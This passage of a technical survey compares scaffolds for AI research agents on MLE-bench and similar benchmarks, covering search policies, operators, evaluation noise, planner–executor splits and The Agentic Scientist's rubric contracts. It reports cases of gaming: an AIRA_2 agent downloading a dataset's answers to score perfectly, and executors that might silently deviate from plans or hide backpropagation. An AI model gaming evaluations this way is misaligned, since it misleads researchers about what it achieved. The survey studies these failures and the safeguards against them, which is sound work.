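*h*(*v* | *u*) = *Q*(*v*) + *c* √( log *N*(*u*) / (*N*(*v*) + *ε*) ).

*Q*(*v*) is the average score of the programs evaluated so far in *v*'s branch, rescaled so that the worst score in the search is 0 and the best is 1. *N*(*v*) counts those evaluations, *N*(*u*) counts the evaluations under the parent, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first term is higher for branches that have scored well, and the second, weighted by the constant *c*, is higher for branches that the search has rarely visited. At the bottom of the tree, the scaffold applies an operator five times to make five new programs. It then uses each new score to update *N* and *Q* at every node on the path back to the root.

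Suppose the root has three branches after 15 evaluations, and *c* is 0.25, the value that Toledo and colleagues used in their main runs:

| Branch | *N* | *Q* | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the small network | 11 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| B, the large network | 3 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| C, the decision trees | 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The search goes to B, although A has the better average. With *c* = 0 it would have stayed with A. If B's next few programs are poor, its *Q* falls, its *N* rises and the search returns to A.

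This made almost no difference with AIDE's operators, even though it seems to address AIDE's main weakness. Toledo and colleagues tried *c* at 0, 0.25 and 0.75 and got nearly the same medal rates each time, and evolutionary search did no better. Switching off AIDE's summary of earlier attempts also had little effect. They concluded that the operators were the bottleneck. The policy's choice of program matters little if the model proposes much the same changes to whichever program it receives.

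They then rewrote the operators in three ways. First, they prompt the model for simple ideas at first and more advanced ones once a program has several children. Second, they give the model only earlier attempts from the same parent when it drafts or improves a program, which discourages repetition, and the whole chain of previous repairs when it debugs, so that it doesn't undo one fix with the next. Third, they encourage longer reasoning in the prompts.

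The tests used MLE-bench Lite, with 24 hours on one H200 graphics processor per run and 20 runs per competition. With the model DeepSeek R1, the medal rates were:

| Operators | Policy | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE's | Greedy | 39.8% |
| New | Greedy | 45.5% |
| New | Monte Carlo tree search | about 47% |

Better operators added nearly six points, and a better search policy then added one or two more. With OpenAI's o3 as the backbone, the greedy and tree-search agents won medals at similar rates. The operators therefore limited the results more than the search policy did. It is harder to say what made the new operators better, because all three changes to them were introduced together. They also produced about twice as much text, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning per step.

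When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview in their own software environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, compared with 35.2% in OpenAI's results. This difference was unrelated to either factor and larger than the effect of each. Their graphics processor was also much more powerful, but that may not explain the difference, since Chan and colleagues had found that AIDE with GPT-4o did about as well without a graphics processor (9.1%) as with one (8.7%). A ten-point gap between scaffolds tested in different laboratories could therefore come entirely from differences in the test setup.

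Later studies have also found that elaborate policies add little by themselves. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks, and a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were rare. An agent that began narrowly and broadened its search when progress stalled beat all six. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* found no significant difference between search policies when a strong coding agent did the work.

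Other developers have focused on what the model sees at each step. *ScienceFlow* describes two examples. ML-Master gives the model memories from a program's parent and siblings. MLE-STAR searches the web for a starting point, because language models tend to fall back on familiar, outdated methods.

### Scores that rise while results fall

More seriously, the share of AIDE's programs that would have won a medal on the hidden test data levelled off and then fell slightly during AIRA's 24-hour runs, even though their validation scores rose throughout. When Toledo and colleagues extended the runs to 90 hours, the medal share for the greedy agent with the new operators peaked at about 53% and then declined. The tree-search agent's share began to decline after about 50 hours.

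Much of the loss arose because the agents did not submit the best programs they had written. If they had submitted the program with the best test score in their tree, instead of the best validation score, their medal rates would have been 9 to 13 points higher. For the tree-search and evolutionary agents, this change alone would have raised medal rates as much as using the test score throughout the search.

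Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting. If they were right, the agents had gradually fitted their programs to quirks in the validation data, and more search would make the problem worse. The same group tested this explanation in the successor, AIRA_2.

### AIRA_2

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, changed three things. They ran many experiments at once, took the scoring away from the agents, and replaced each single-call operator with a ReAct agent. The system works like this:

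1. Before the search begins, the scaffold splits the labelled data once: 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. Whenever a worker is free, the scaffold picks a parent program from the population. In 15% of cases it picks two, for a crossover.
3. The worker, a ReAct agent with its own graphics processor, studies the parent, runs small experiments, fixes its own errors and submits a new program.
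4. The scaffold evaluates that program in a separate container (an isolated software environment). The agent receives the score but never sees the answers behind it.
5. When time runs out, the scaffold submits the program that did best on the last 10%.

No worker waits for another, so a six-hour training run on one processor doesn't hold up the other seven. The search picks parents by rank because scores from different competitions have very different scales. In a population of *N* programs, the one with rank *r* (1 is best) is chosen with probability proportional to (*N* − *r* + 1)^(1/*T*). The main runs used *T* = 0.2, which in a population of ten gives the best program a 45% chance, the second 27% and the third 15%. This is close to greedy, but a program slightly behind the best still has some chance of being chosen.

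Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA_2 on MLE-bench-30, a set of 30 competitions, mostly of medium difficulty. The main measure was percentile rank, the share of entrants on the human leaderboard that the agent beats. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight processors, AIRA_2 averaged 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. The best of the other systems compared, CobraAgent from the company Dalpha, averaged 72.7%. CobraAgent came out after AIRA_2 had been built and tested.

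That comparison gave the systems unequal compute, since CobraAgent ran on one processor for 24 hours and AIRA_2 had eight. After three hours, or the same 24 processor-hours, AIRA_2 had reached 71.7%, about level with CobraAgent. CobraAgent also won more medals in 24 hours (78.9% against 72.2%), though AIRA_2 won far more golds (41.1% against 16.7%). With Gemini 3.0 Pro on a single processor, AIRA_2 reached 56.8%, well below the 69.6% of FM-Agent 2.0 with the same model and number of processors. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AIRA_2 for large compute budgets and that it may be a poor choice for small ones.

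### What each part contributed

The ablations, in which Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one part at a time, are more informative because they hold the backbone constant. All of them used Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the figures are average percentile ranks:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight processors | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four processors | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
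| One processor | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight processors, no shared population | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Single-call operators instead of ReAct agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4 points, so the small gaps may be due to chance.

Without a shared population, eight agents kept starting from scratch, and the scaffold submitted the best result. They improved quickly, then stalled at about the level that one processor eventually reached with a population to build on, so the seven extra processors sped up the search but barely improved its final result. When the workers shared a population and could build on what the others had found, eight outperformed one even at equal compute, leading by 3.1 points at 24 processor-hours and by 7.5 at 144. Shen and colleagues' autoresearch study lacked this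 equal-compute comparison.

The group also fitted a formula for the percentile rank *P* of *N* workers after *t* hours:

*P* = 100 · *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* log(*γt* + 1) log(*βN* + 1).

The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* were fitted to the runs with Gemini 3.0. More workers and more time both help, with diminishing returns. For a fixed budget of *C* = *Nt* processor-hours, *g* is largest when *γt* = *βN*, which gives *N* = √(*γC*/*β*). With the fitted values, the best way to use 24 processor-hours is to run four workers for six hours each, and quadrupling the budget roughly doubles the best number of workers. The formula closely matches the data it was fitted to. It also predicted the results of eight workers with Gemini 3.1 from runs with one and two, with a typical error of 3.6 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't expect it to hold for other designs.

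Ko and colleagues trained a small language model to predict what a script would print, including its errors and validation score, without running it. This is an alternative to adding processors, which is an expensive way around slow experiments. The model's predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new scripts on competitions it had been trained on. AIDE's average performance rose by up to 22.1% when it used the model to compare four candidates at each step and ran only the chosen one, or sometimes none.

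### Overfitting or noise

Letting agents score their own programs caused the largest loss over 72 hours. Runs that did this gained nothing between 24 and 72 hours, while the full system gained about four points.

In AIDE and AIRA, every script contains its own validation code and may split the data differently, so scores may not be fully comparable. A program can take the lead because its split was easy or because its code has a bug. In one competition, an agent had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Its script stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function up for numbers, and the function returned an error of zero whatever the predictions were. A greedy search would have built on that script for the rest of the run.

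AIRA_2's fixed split allowed a direct test for overfitting. The search optimizes scores on the same 10% of the data for up to 72 hours. If the programs were overfitting to that 10%, choosing the final program by its score there should give worse test results as the run goes on. Test results kept improving instead, and choosing by the untouched 10% was barely better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the earlier decline came from inconsistent evaluation.

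This is good evidence against the overfitting explanation, at least for runs of this length. It is less clear which kind of inconsistency caused the problem, because the new protocol used a fixed split, hid the answers and moved scoring outside the agent's control all at once. Some error also remains, because picking the final program by its test score would still gain about four points. The protocol also requires someone to prepare the splits for each task, and the programs train on only 80% of the labelled data.

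The result also casts some doubt on AIRA's finding about search policies. If the scores were misleading, a more sophisticated policy had little reliable information to guide its search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that noise confounded the earlier comparison, but they didn't repeat it with the new evaluation. Their ablation compares runs with and without a shared population, so it doesn't test whether tree search beats a greedy policy.

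Hidden scoring can't stop an agent from finding the answers elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent research, AIRA_2 beat the best published result on 11. When the group read the code, they judged only six of those 11 results clean. In a task that involved answering questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the correct answers and scored a perfect 1.0. The clean results were mostly on tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch, such as predicting molecular properties.

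### A ReAct loop inside the search

The outer part of the design hardly changed from AIDE to AIRA_2. Ordinary code still keeps the set of candidate programs and picks which one to start from. The operator did change, from a single model call to a ReAct loop. A single-agent loop can run inside a search over programs, so the two aren't competing designs.

The loop's measured benefit was modest, at 5.5 points after three hours, 3.2 after 24 and 2.3 after 72, and the last two are smaller than the standard errors. The gap may shrink because the outer search does the same debugging as the ReAct agent, only more slowly. When a single-call operator writes a script that crashes, the script and its error message go back to the scaffold, and a later call can repair it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect a larger benefit on tasks that need more tools, such as web browsing, but they haven't tested this.

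In one AIRA_2 example, from a competition on the magnetic interactions between atoms, a worker gave its model an additional quantity to predict, and the score fell. A greedy policy would have returned to the earlier program, but AIRA_2's scaffold happened to pick the weaker one as the next parent. The worker that received it found from the log that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and reached a bronze-medal score. Later crossovers raised that to gold, while no other agent in the comparison had won a medal in that competition. The recovery depended on both a policy that sometimes returns to a worse program and an agent able to work out why it was worse.

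AIRA_2 is still not a planner–executor design, because the scaffold chooses where to start but the worker both decides what to try and tries it. The worker receives an actual program with its score and logs, rather than a written description of an experiment that it could misread. Toledo and colleagues had suggested using one agent as an operator for generating ideas and another for writing and debugging the code. AIRA_2 adopted only part of that suggestion, and each of its workers still does both jobs.

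## A research agent and a development agent: R&D-Agent and AgentX

R&D-Agent, a system from Microsoft, separates the two jobs that each AIRA_2 worker combines. A Research Agent decides what to try, and a Development Agent writes, repairs and runs the code. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) modelled this split on how human data scientists work and tested it on MLE-bench.

### One round of R&D-Agent

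The system repeats the same steps until its time runs out:

1. The scaffold sets a plan for the current stage of the run. In the first hour or so, the plan calls for new ideas that are cheap to test. A few hours later it allows expensive methods, such as combining the predictions of several models.
2. The scaffold picks an earlier program to start from.
3. The Research Agent studies that program and the data, and names the most important problem. It forms a hypothesis about what would solve the problem and why, and drafts several ideas. A language model compares the ideas without running them, and only the most promising one goes to the Development Agent.
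4. The Development Agent writes the code and tries it on a small sample of the training data, repairing it until it runs and the results make sense.
5. The program trains on the full data. The scaffold records its score, together with the idea, the code and the program it came from.

Debugging on the small sample in step 4 saves a lot of time. If a full training run takes 35 minutes and a run on the sample takes two, finding three bugs that each appear at the end of a run takes six minutes instead of 105. When Yang and colleagues made the agent debug on the full data, the medal rate fell from about 35% to 24.0%, the largest drop in their ablations.

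The Research Agent works from a fuller record than the planner in the leaf example, which received only a written report. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) describes this record as past hypotheses with their code and scores. The developer side has its own memory of coding errors. When a new error appears, the developer side looks up similar errors from earlier in the run and adds the fixes that worked to the prompt. R&D-Agent cannot search either memory when it starts another competition.

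### Sharing and merging branches

R&D-Agent runs several branches in parallel. It makes the branches' first ideas as different from one another as possible, because later steps depend heavily on the first. After that, each step builds on the best program in its branch.

The branches also exchange hypotheses. When a branch proposes hypothesis *i*, the scaffold draws some earlier hypotheses *j* from the record, each with probability proportional to e^(*U*ᵢⱼ), where

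*U*ᵢⱼ = *α* *S*ᵢⱼ e^(−*γL*) + *β* tanh(*Δ*ᵢⱼ).

*S*ᵢⱼ measures how similar the two hypotheses are in meaning, and *L* is the length of the path so far. *Δ*ᵢⱼ is the gap between the best score in *j*'s branch and the best score anywhere, so it is zero or negative. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set the weights. Similarity matters most at the start and less as the path grows, which is meant to make the choice depend mainly on the scores. A language model then receives the drawn hypotheses, the branch's own and the best one from any branch. It may pick one, alter one or write a new one.

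The score term may have little effect in practice. Yang and colleagues give *U* a range of −2 to 2, so *β* can be at most 2. A branch that trails the leader by 0.02 in accuracy is then only about 4% less likely to supply a hypothesis, unless the system rescales the scores first. Replacing this scheme with a simpler memory lowered the medal rate from 35.1% to 32.0%, the smallest loss in the ablations.

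In the final stage, the Research Agent looks for strengths in different branches that could work together and proposes a program that combines them. The Development Agent builds it like any other idea. To choose what to submit, the system scores the top programs from all branches on the same validation data. In one run, it won medals in 34.7% of competitions, only 2.6 points below the 37.3% that a perfect choice among its programs would have won. The AIRA agents lost 9 to 13 points at this stage.

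Using a single chain instead of parallel branches cut the medal rate to 25.3%. It also cut the number of rounds per competition from 46 to 19, so much of the loss may come from running fewer experiments.

### A different model for each role

Choosing an experiment takes a few model calls that need careful reasoning, while writing and debugging code takes many more, which a faster, cheaper model may handle well enough. With GPT-5 in both roles, R&D-Agent spent an average of $6.99 per competition on research and $13.75 on development, so using a cheaper model for development can save more than using one for research.

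Yang and colleagues tried this with the reasoning model o3 as the researcher and GPT-4.1 as the developer. The medal rates on the full MLE-bench were:

| Version | Research Agent | Development Agent | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o1-preview | o1-preview | 22.4% |
| May 2025 | o3 | GPT-4.1 | 22.45% |
| May 2025, with merged branches | o3 | GPT-4.1 | 24.0% |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 18.6% |
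| October 2025 | o3 | o3 | 25.3% |
| October 2025 | o3 | GPT-4.1 | 29.3% |
| October 2025, average of three runs | o3 | GPT-4.1 | 29.7% |
| October 2025, average of three runs | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 35.1% |

The May results in the first version of the paper by Yang and colleagues don't show whether mixing models helped, because the single-model setup used an older model. The October results include the right controls. The mixed pair scored 29.3% and o3 alone scored 25.3%, a difference Yang and colleagues credit to the two-role design. However, these scores match 22 and 19 medals in 75 competitions, so each probably comes from one run. Three repeated runs of the mixed setup differed by about one medal, so the three-medal gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

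Even if the gap is real, it is evidence for using GPT-4.1 to write the code, which doesn't require two agents. A single scaffold can call one model to plan and another to code, as Yang and colleagues did when they ran ML-Master, a tree-search system, with the same pair of models. It scored 18.2% with the pair and 16.9% with GPT-5 alone.

R&D-Agent easily outscored those ML-Master runs, which used the same models, hardware and 12-hour limit. But ML-Master had scored 29.3% in its developers' own tests, with a different model and a faster processor, so it may have been poorly suited to Yang and colleagues' setup. The two systems also differ in far more than the division of labour.

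Yang and colleagues removed the planning, the branches, the multi-step reasoning, the shared memory, the debugging method and the final scoring in their ablations, but each time they kept a separate researcher and developer. Their results therefore don't show how much the split contributes. The benchmark TasteVal includes a matched test of this question. *ScienceFlow*, whose identical workers each plan and code, reached a much higher score of 70.2% in August 2026, although it used a newer model, 24 hours and up to two processors.

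### What a cheaper executor saves and loses

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied mixed teams much more thoroughly in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, though their tasks covered general tool use, medical records, financial documents, mathematics and software repair rather than machine-learning research. They tested all 16 planner–executor pairings of four commercial models, as well as smaller models that users can run on their own hardware.

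The executor cost a median of six times as much as the planner because it must process every tool's output. A team with Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B as executor scored 80.6% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, at a twelfth of the cost of using Claude in both roles. On medical records, the same pair scored 93.3% at half the cost.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues compared each mixed team with what the same money would buy if the two models worked in separate single-model teams and split the tasks. On software repair, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points above this baseline, but Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points below it. Evidently, a strong planner can write plans that a particular executor cannot use.

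Whether to spend more on the planner or the executor depends on the task. On questions about financial documents, two sizes of the Qwen model gave these scores:

| | Small executor | Large executor |
|---|---|---|
| Small planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Large planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

The larger executor raised the score by 31 points with the small planner and 37 with the large one. The larger planner lowered the score with either executor. On medical records, where most of the difficulty lies in choosing the right query, the larger planner raised the score by an average of 29 points and the larger executor by only three.

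Every team in the study had a separate planner, so the study doesn't test whether separating planning from execution helps. The mix of models may matter more than the number of roles. On general tool use, a team whose planner, checker and executor ran on three different models scored 83.8%, while teams that used one model for all three roles scored between 69% and 72%.

The savings may be smaller in machine-learning research. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues left out the cost of running the tools because it was under 5% of the cost of the language models. A training run can cost far more than that. If a cheap executor needs two extra training runs to get an idea working, those runs could cost more than the executor saves on tokens.

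### AgentX and its four-part proposal

AgentX-Model, the latest version of AgentX, applies the two-role design to a large business's recommender systems. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes a Research Agent that reads papers and past results, and a Model Agent that changes the code and trains the models. Both agents ran on GLM-5.2, so any benefit from the split can't come from using different language models.

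The Research Agent hands over a written proposal with four parts:

*P* = (*q*, *s*, *δ*, *ν*),

where *q* is the research question, *s* the starting code, *δ* the proposed change and *ν* the evaluation design, including the results to compare against and what would count as success. (The Agentic Scientist goes further, with typed contracts and scoring rubrics.) Inside the Research Agent, an Assembler writes the proposal and an Auditor with a separate context checks it against the code. The Model Agent receives only the version that the Auditor approved.

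The Model Agent may then work for several rounds before it reports. In each round it plans a change, codes it, checks it in a short test, trains the model and studies the result. It returns the code and measurements from every round, along with any questions it couldn't settle.

Those extra rounds can rescue an idea that fails at first. One proposal combined parts of two earlier models, and the first attempt scored worse than either. A planner that saw only this result might well have dropped the idea. The Model Agent detected sudden jumps in the training loss and added a normalisation step, which raised the AUC from 0.7741 to 0.7800, slightly above the better of the two earlier models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example (say, an advert that somebody clicked) above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

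Keeping the code from every round is also important, because in 91 of 189 experiments with several measured rounds, the last round scored below an earlier one.

### One proposal from start to finish

In the clearest example, the Model Agent adapted a published method that sends each prediction task to selected parts of a shared network, and AUC rose from 0.7737 to 0.7789. Staff then found that the live model overestimated how often people would click on adverts overall. AUC does not measure this error because it depends only on how well the model ranks the adverts.

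PCOC measures this problem by dividing the total of the predictions by the total of the actual outcomes, so a perfect value is 1. The Research Agent proposed that training might not penalise such errors enough, and requested a diagnostic experiment with ten times the penalty. The model's learned correction hardly changed, and PCOC on the test data was 0.954. The Model Agent concluded that an even larger penalty wouldn't help and suggested looking at the prediction totals.

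This led to the next proposal:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a correction calculated from the training data reduce the error? |
| Starting code | The program from the diagnostic experiment |
| Proposed change | Multiply predictions by total outcomes divided by total predictions, both taken from the training data |
| Evaluation design | Measure PCOC before and after the correction in the same run, and check that the ranking is still good |

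The Assembler's first draft had two serious mistakes. It targeted a different prediction task from the one with the problem, and it cited the original baseline code instead of the diagnostic program. The draft had passed the automated checks, but the Auditor caught both mistakes by reading the earlier report and code. Without this review, the Model Agent could have produced a valid score for the wrong task. The corrected proposal was ready about 20 minutes after the first review request.

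The first training run collapsed, with an AUC of 0.5. The Model Agent then ran the same code twice more successfully. PCOC improved from 0.952 to 0.963 in one run and from 0.948 to 0.960 in the other, reducing the error by about 23% each time.

The repair was modest. Most of the original improvement in ranking was gone, with AUC at 0.7756 and 0.7753 in the two runs. The remaining improvement was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same program (0.0022). The correction also raised the predictions, although the complaint about the live model was that its predictions were too high. The result shows that the hand-off can carry an investigation through several experiments, but not that the live problem was solved.

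### What the production results measure

Over about 25 days, AgentX completed 636 experiments that changed a model, and 560 of them beat the business baseline. This 88% is not a success rate for new ideas, because most experiments started from a model that was already better than the baseline. An experiment that made such a model slightly worse could still count as a win. In the setting that supplied most of the data, comparisons with earlier models look quite different:

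| Best AUC was higher than | Follow-ups to one earlier experiment | Combinations of several |
|---|---|---|
| The business baseline | 157 of 168 | 302 of 308 |
| The best direct parent | 46 of 91 | 6 of 139 |
| Every ancestor | 7 of 77 | 5 of 120 |

The totals shrink down the table because fewer experiments had complete records to compare. Even these figures are generous, because the comparison used each experiment's best round and counted a gain of just over 0.000001 as higher. The noise between runs is about 2,000 times larger than that.

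Live tests are stronger evidence because they measure what customers do. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues report results from the five latest. Advertising spend in a target group rose by 15–20% in one test and 5–10% in another. In a third, watch time rose by 0.3–0.8% with a model that needed about 10% less computation. These models had already passed offline testing, so their results are a poor guide to a typical AgentX experiment.

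Yang, Zhuang and colleagues also tested how well an agent picks the next experiment. They replayed the records of past experiments and let different policies choose 20, revealing each result only after the choice. In the largest set, random choice reached an average best AUC of 0.7823, compared with 0.7800 for an agent with a free choice and 0.7807 for one restricted to a fixed rotation of experiment types. In a smaller set, the free agent needed about 11 choices to find the best model, while random choice needed 18. All the candidates came from proposals the system had already selected and run, so the test measures how well an agent orders good options, not how well it generates them.

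Yang, Zhuang and colleagues split the work to keep the Research Agent's context short, but they didn't compare this design with a single agent doing both jobs with the same model and budget. They also didn't measure what the company's engineers would have achieved in the same 25 days.

### Revising plans in one loop and executing them in another

In R&D-Agent and AgentX, results from each experiment shape the next idea. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a research problem and produces a paper, with most of the planning done before any experiment runs.

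In the leader loop, "professor" agents develop a pool of ten proposals over five generations. They write new proposals from published papers, fix weaknesses in existing ones and combine pairs. A panel of language-model reviewers rates the proposals, and the highest-rated survive. The best one goes to the follower loop, where "doctoral student" agents turn it into a to-do list, write the paper section by section and run code where needed. They revise each step just before starting it and adjust the remaining steps afterwards. The results never return to the professors, so after a failed experiment the students can change how they carry out the plan, but the system can't switch to another proposal.

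With GPT-5 as its backbone, the system wrote papers that a language-model judge scored at an average of 4.01 out of 5 on problems taken from award-winning papers, compared with 3.94 for the best baseline, Agent Laboratory. On a second set of problems, the scores were 3.69 and 3.45. These gains are small, and the judge's scores are a weak measure. When human experts ranked 20 of the papers, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.46 with the judge's (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The system also had an advantage because it chose its proposals by their ratings from language-model reviewers, and a language model then graded the papers.

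Zhang and colleagues don't report equal budgets for their system and the baselines. They give costs only for versions of their own system, leaving out the time spent on experiments:

| Version | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loop | 212 seconds | 575,005 |
| Leader loop only | 1,016 seconds | 859,461 |
| Follower loop only | 378 seconds | 787,136 |
| Both loops | 1,558 seconds | 1,751,901 |

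The full system used three times as many tokens as the version with neither loop. Removing the leader loop mainly lowered the ratings for excitement and contribution, and removing the follower loop's revisions mainly lowered the soundness rating. Each loop therefore seems to work as intended, but a simpler system might have improved as much with the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found that the coding agent sometimes built something different from what the paper described, an error that a judge reading only the paper could easily miss.

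## A written contract between ideation and execution: The Agentic Scientist

One way to catch a coding agent that builds the wrong thing is to list beforehand what the program must contain, then check the program against the list. The Agentic Scientist, released by the Tokyo company Sakana AI in October 2026, does this for every experiment. An ideation agent, the planner, writes a short contract that an execution agent must fulfil. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) present this design as an improvement on the company's two earlier systems.

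Both systems could turn an idea into a finished research paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first of them and tried it on three topics: diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise), language models, and grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. People wrote a code template for each topic, and a coding assistant worked through the experiments in sequence.

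Version 2, from 2025, needed no templates. It replaced the sequence with a tree search based on AIDE and ran experiments in parallel. A workshop at a major machine-learning conference accepted one of its papers after peer review. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that workshops have a much lower bar for acceptance than main conferences. Sakana AI had the organisers' permission for the test and withdrew the paper before publication, as planned.

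According to Lange and colleagues, the earlier systems checked only loosely whether the code had implemented the idea, which could lead to weak experiments and overfitting. The Agentic Scientist adds the contract and a set of checks, and it runs each agent inside a ready-made coding program such as Claude Code or Codex. Lange and colleagues call these programs harnesses, and the Agentic Scientist is the scaffold around them.

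### One research cycle

Before the search starts, the system needs an initial program and an evaluation program that returns a score. A second evaluation program can test the winning program after the search. Agents can draft all of these from a written brief, but the drafts may fail on larger tasks, so the researchers prepared the five main test tasks by hand.

Each cycle then tests one idea:

1. The ideation agent reads the task, recent ideas and attempts, a description of the best program so far, and conclusions from earlier cycles. It may open files, but it may not run code or change the program.
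2. It writes a title, a falsifiable hypothesis (one that the experiment could prove wrong), an ordered plan and a list of rubrics. A rubric is a check that the result either passes or fails. At least one must concern the implementation and at least one a measured result.
3. The scaffold rejects the bundle if a field is missing or the rubrics' identifiers don't match. Otherwise the bundle becomes the contract.
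4. The execution agent receives the contract, the evaluator and the best program in a separate workspace. It edits a copy of the program and runs the evaluator.
5. It goes through the rubrics and records a pass or fail for each, with evidence.
6. If every rubric passes or the evaluation budget runs out, it stops and records what it learned. Otherwise it edits a new copy and tries again.

In the leaf example, a contract might look like this:

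| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Restore the full image size |
| Hypothesis | Shrinking hides the small spots that mark the rare disease, so training at 512 pixels will raise accuracy on it above 52% |
| Plan | Load the photographs at 512 pixels; keep fewer in memory at once; change nothing else |
| Implementation rubric | The network receives 512-pixel photographs throughout |
| Metric rubric | Accuracy on the rare disease is above 52% |

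An executor that ran out of memory and shrank the photographs without reporting it would now fail the implementation rubric. The next ideation agent could see that the hypothesis was still untested.

The contract is "typed", meaning its fields have a fixed format that ordinary code can check. This check doesn't cover whether the hypothesis is sensible or whether the plan would test it, and the Agentic Scientist has no reviewer like AgentX's Auditor to judge either during the search.

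Every run of the evaluator counts against the evaluation budget, including crashes and repeats, and the execution agent may not run any other code, even for a quick test. This stops an agent from trying 20 settings in private and reporting the best as a single experiment. But it also rules out quick debugging on a small sample, which R&D-Agent relied on. In two of the Agentic Scientist's case studies, each idea got a single evaluation, so a crash ended the attempt.

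Crashes seem to have been rare, at least in one of those case studies. Four combinations of model and harness each spent 30 cycles designing an optimizer for robot control, and 116 of the 120 evaluations were valid. An evaluation counted as valid if the program ran within the rules, even if the program didn't do what the contract described.

### Why passing the rubrics doesn't make a program the best

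After each attempt, the system makes two separate decisions. It marks the contract as complete if every rubric passes. It replaces the worker's best program if the new one is correct and scores strictly higher. All four combinations are possible:

| | Score is higher | Score is not higher |
|---|---|---|
| Every rubric passes | Contract complete, new best program | Contract complete, old program stays |
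| Some rubric fails | Contract incomplete, new best program | Contract incomplete, old program stays |

The decisions are separate because the system uses the rubrics to judge whether the experiment tested the idea, and the score to choose which program to build on. Suppose the executor shrinks the leaf photographs to 384 pixels to save memory, and overall accuracy rises from 0.884 to 0.890. The program is worth keeping if the gain is real, but the hypothesis about 512 pixels is still untested. If a higher score completed the contract, the ideation agent would take the result as support for that hypothesis. If only programs that passed every rubric could become the best, the system would discard an accidental improvement.

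The drawback is that a rule-breaking program can become the starting point for the next cycle. This matters when the rule defines the research question. One project used the system to study Error Diffusion, a way of training networks without backpropagation, the standard method. A program with hidden backpropagation might well score higher, but the researchers would learn nothing about Error Diffusion from it. They wrote a rubric against this and counted a high score as progress only if the program also met the rubrics.

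The required metric rubric makes the two decisions harder to separate. If the executor trains faithfully at 512 pixels and accuracy on the rare disease stays at 50%, the experiment has refuted the hypothesis. But the contract still counts as incomplete, so an executor with evaluations left will keep adjusting the program to try to make the idea work. The separate record for each rubric at least shows which one failed.

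The execution agent also grades its own work. An agent that has misread the plan may misread the rubric in the same way. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that using the same models to do the research and to review it is circular, and suggest using reviewers from several model families.

### What the workers share

Several workers can run cycles at the same time, taking them from a common queue. Each worker has its own folder and best program. At the start of a cycle, a worker reads the shared memory and the other workers' conclusions, each a paragraph of under 300 words about which directions look promising. At the end, it adds its own conclusion. Workers don't communicate during a cycle, so one that is halfway through a two-hour training run can't react to what another has just found.

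During the search, workers share lessons but not programs. If one worker finds that a new loss function helps, another can read about it but has to reimplement it in its own program. In AIRA_2, by contrast, any worker could start from any program in the shared population. The Agentic Scientist's separate lines of work should preserve variety, which Shen and colleagues' parallel workers lacked. When the search ends, the scaffold picks the best correct program from all the workers.

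A long memory can also hinder a search, as Huang and colleagues suspected their research log did. The Agentic Scientist can archive its memory at regular intervals and restart with only the best programs. In the fine-tuning runs described next, it did so every 20 cycles.

Agents then study the selected program by removing one new component at a time to see which ones matter and by running further analyses. They write a paper whose figures and claims must link to recorded results.

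### Improving a reinforcement-learning program

Lange and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on a program that trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to solve mathematics problems. The agents could use 6,000 problems for training and 1,500 for validation, but they never saw the test problems.

The starting program used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times. If the attempts receive rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, attempt *i* gets the weight

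*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct and correct answers earn a reward of 1, each correct attempt has a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, the comparison provides no training signal.

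The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and had 50 cycles. Each evaluation trained the model for one to two hours on two H100 GPUs, so a single worker needed roughly 50 to 100 hours for the whole search.

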